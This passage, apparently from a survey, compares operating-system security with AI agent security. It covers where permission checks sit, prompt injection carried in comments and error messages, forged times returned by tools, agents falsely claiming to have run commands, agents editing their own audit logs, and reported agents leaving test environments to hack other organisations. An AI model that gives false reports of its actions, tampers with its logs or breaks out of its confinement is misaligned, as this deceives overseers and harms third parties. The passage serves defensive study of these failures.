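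The drawback is that the agent loses authority it may need. Suppose the user asks it to close issue 745 if the discussion shows that the work is finished. Once the agent has read comments from the public, it would have only the public's rights, and members of the public can't close the issue. No wording in the comments could get around the rule, so the remaining problem is one of policy. Someone would have to decide which outside text may lead to which actions, and this is hard because many useful tasks depend on outside text in this way.

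### What clicks and system calls leave out

A check can use only the information available at the point where it runs. Operating systems offer several points, each suited to different rules. SELinux checks a process's requests to the kernel, while Android's permissions control requests for services such as the camera. Christodorescu and colleagues observe that agents typically turn a sentence directly into a tool call, with no layers in between. A browser agent's tool call may be only a click at a screen position, and the same click could open the next page or delete an account.

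CaMeL, FIDES and ceLLMate show two ways to find a better place for the permission check. CaMeL and FIDES add a layer that puts the agent's plan in a form software can examine before the agent acts. CeLLMate uses a layer that already exists. A browser agent's clicks take effect only when the browser sends the website a message, which usually identifies the action. CeLLMate applies its rules to these messages, with help from the website's developers. Deriving those rules automatically from a user's request is still unsolved.

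Operating system designers had the same problem and often solved it by moving the check, as the developers of Linux Security Modules did with their hooks. Placing checks better should help agents in the same way.

But a simple rule cannot judge whether content is true, wherever the permission check is placed. A message to GitLab can show that the agent is posting a comment on issue 745, but not whether the work the comment describes is done. The kernel never checked whether a user's notes were accurate either, though a text editor saves what its user typed, while an agent's comment may reflect whatever a stranger wrote on the last page the agent read.

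Li and colleagues point out that an agent may also claim to have run a command without running it, which leaves the operation in a third state, claimed but not performed. No operating system mechanism has to handle that state. A log of actual tool calls would expose the false claim if someone compared the log with what the agent said.

### Five problems without an operating system counterpart

Li and colleagues compiled their own list of five differences, each a case where the operating system's defense depends on a property that agents don't have. The repairs in the table follow their recommendations.

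| Problem | Why it matters | Possible repair |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes its own audit log | Investigators can't rely on a record that the agent can edit | A log outside the agent that accepts only additions |
| A resumed session trusts what it loads | A forged record can pass as the user's message | Verifying saved sessions before loading them |
| There is no trusted clock | A tool's output can set the time | Time supplied directly by the harness |
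| Errors arrive as ordinary text | Whoever controls the text can influence the next action | Errors that the harness handles before the model reads them |
| Tokens cost money | Limits on memory or processor time don't cap the bill | A budget that stops the task |

Two tasks, renewing a certificate and waiting for a ban on software changes to end, tested how agents handle a false date or time. When a note contained a false date, none of the 30 runs went wrong, because the agents checked the computer's own clock. When a tool returned a false time, the agents accepted it in all 15 runs. An agent could therefore release software too early even though its rule about waiting was correct. An agent without shell access would have no second source for the time.

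One of the monitor tests shows how error text can steer an agent. Claude Code's monitor wrongly refused an action on a harmless test file, and the refusal message included a note that the agent could try another tool. A model can treat an error message as advice, whereas a Unix program can only respond to an error code in the way its programmer specified.

"No counterpart" is too strong for some of the five. Multics intruders also altered the system's records. Token costs have a precedent too, since companies such as Tymshare charged for computer time, and a runaway program could presumably run up a large bill. Li and colleagues themselves class the log and session problems as changed forms of older mechanisms, and the other three as at least partly new.

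Only the error messages depend on the model's use of language, and they are another case of data that the model may treat as instructions. Developers can fix the rest with ordinary engineering in the harness. Until they do, some of these gaps can defeat a boundary. For example, a rule that depends on the date can fail if the clock is wrong.

### When the confined program looks for flaws

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that agents had left their test environments and hacked other organizations (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*). OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's Claude attacked three organizations. An agent confined by a boundary may therefore find flaws itself.

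Not all of these incidents involved breaking out of a sandbox. According to Reuters, Anthropic's disclosure concerned a misconfiguration. OpenAI reported a separate case in which an outside testing company, Irregular, mistakenly left its agents with internet access. These cases are better evidence of how easily people misconfigure a boundary than of how well agents can break one.

Operating systems have faced confined parties that look for flaws before, as when Air Force testers did so on Multics. Few users in 1973 had the testers' skill, but an ordinary user may now have a capable agent running all day, and that agent could defeat a boundary by finding a flaw in it. This danger doesn't come from language, and the measures that protect against skilled human attackers still apply.

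### Users were always deceivable

Pirch and colleagues think the lessons of operating systems still apply when a model is easy to deceive, because users always were too, and designers built kernels to enforce their rules anyway. They see little prospect of making models resistant to manipulation in the foreseeable future, so they rely on the runtime instead.

They also argue that developers could isolate tool calls from one another, much as a kernel isolates processes. Each call would have explicit inputs and outputs and receive only the data it needs, so text from one tool could not freely influence the next.

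This argument is a good answer to the problems of mixed instructions and fallible checks because it puts the boundary where the attacker's words can't change it. It is a weaker answer to policy problems, since a kernel will enforce a rule that is too broad as strictly as a good one.

The comparison with deceived users also shows how little a kernel protects them. If Alice runs a malicious program on a traditional Unix system, the kernel protects itself and Bob's private files, but the program can copy or delete everything Alice owns. That would be a disaster for Alice, even though every boundary held. The owner of a personal agent is in the same position, since they usually care most about protecting their own mail, files and accounts. Android improved on this by giving each app its own user ID, and a sandbox can isolate an agent in a similar way.

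Deceived agents can also do damage faster than deceived people. Someone who falls for a phishing message may make one mistake and then become suspicious, while an agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn. And if a company runs a thousand copies of one agent, the same message may deceive all of them, whereas people differ in what they will believe.

Strict limits work well when the task doesn't need the dangerous right. But an assistant that answers email from strangers has to read its owner's private records and send replies, and those are the rights it would misuse if deceived.
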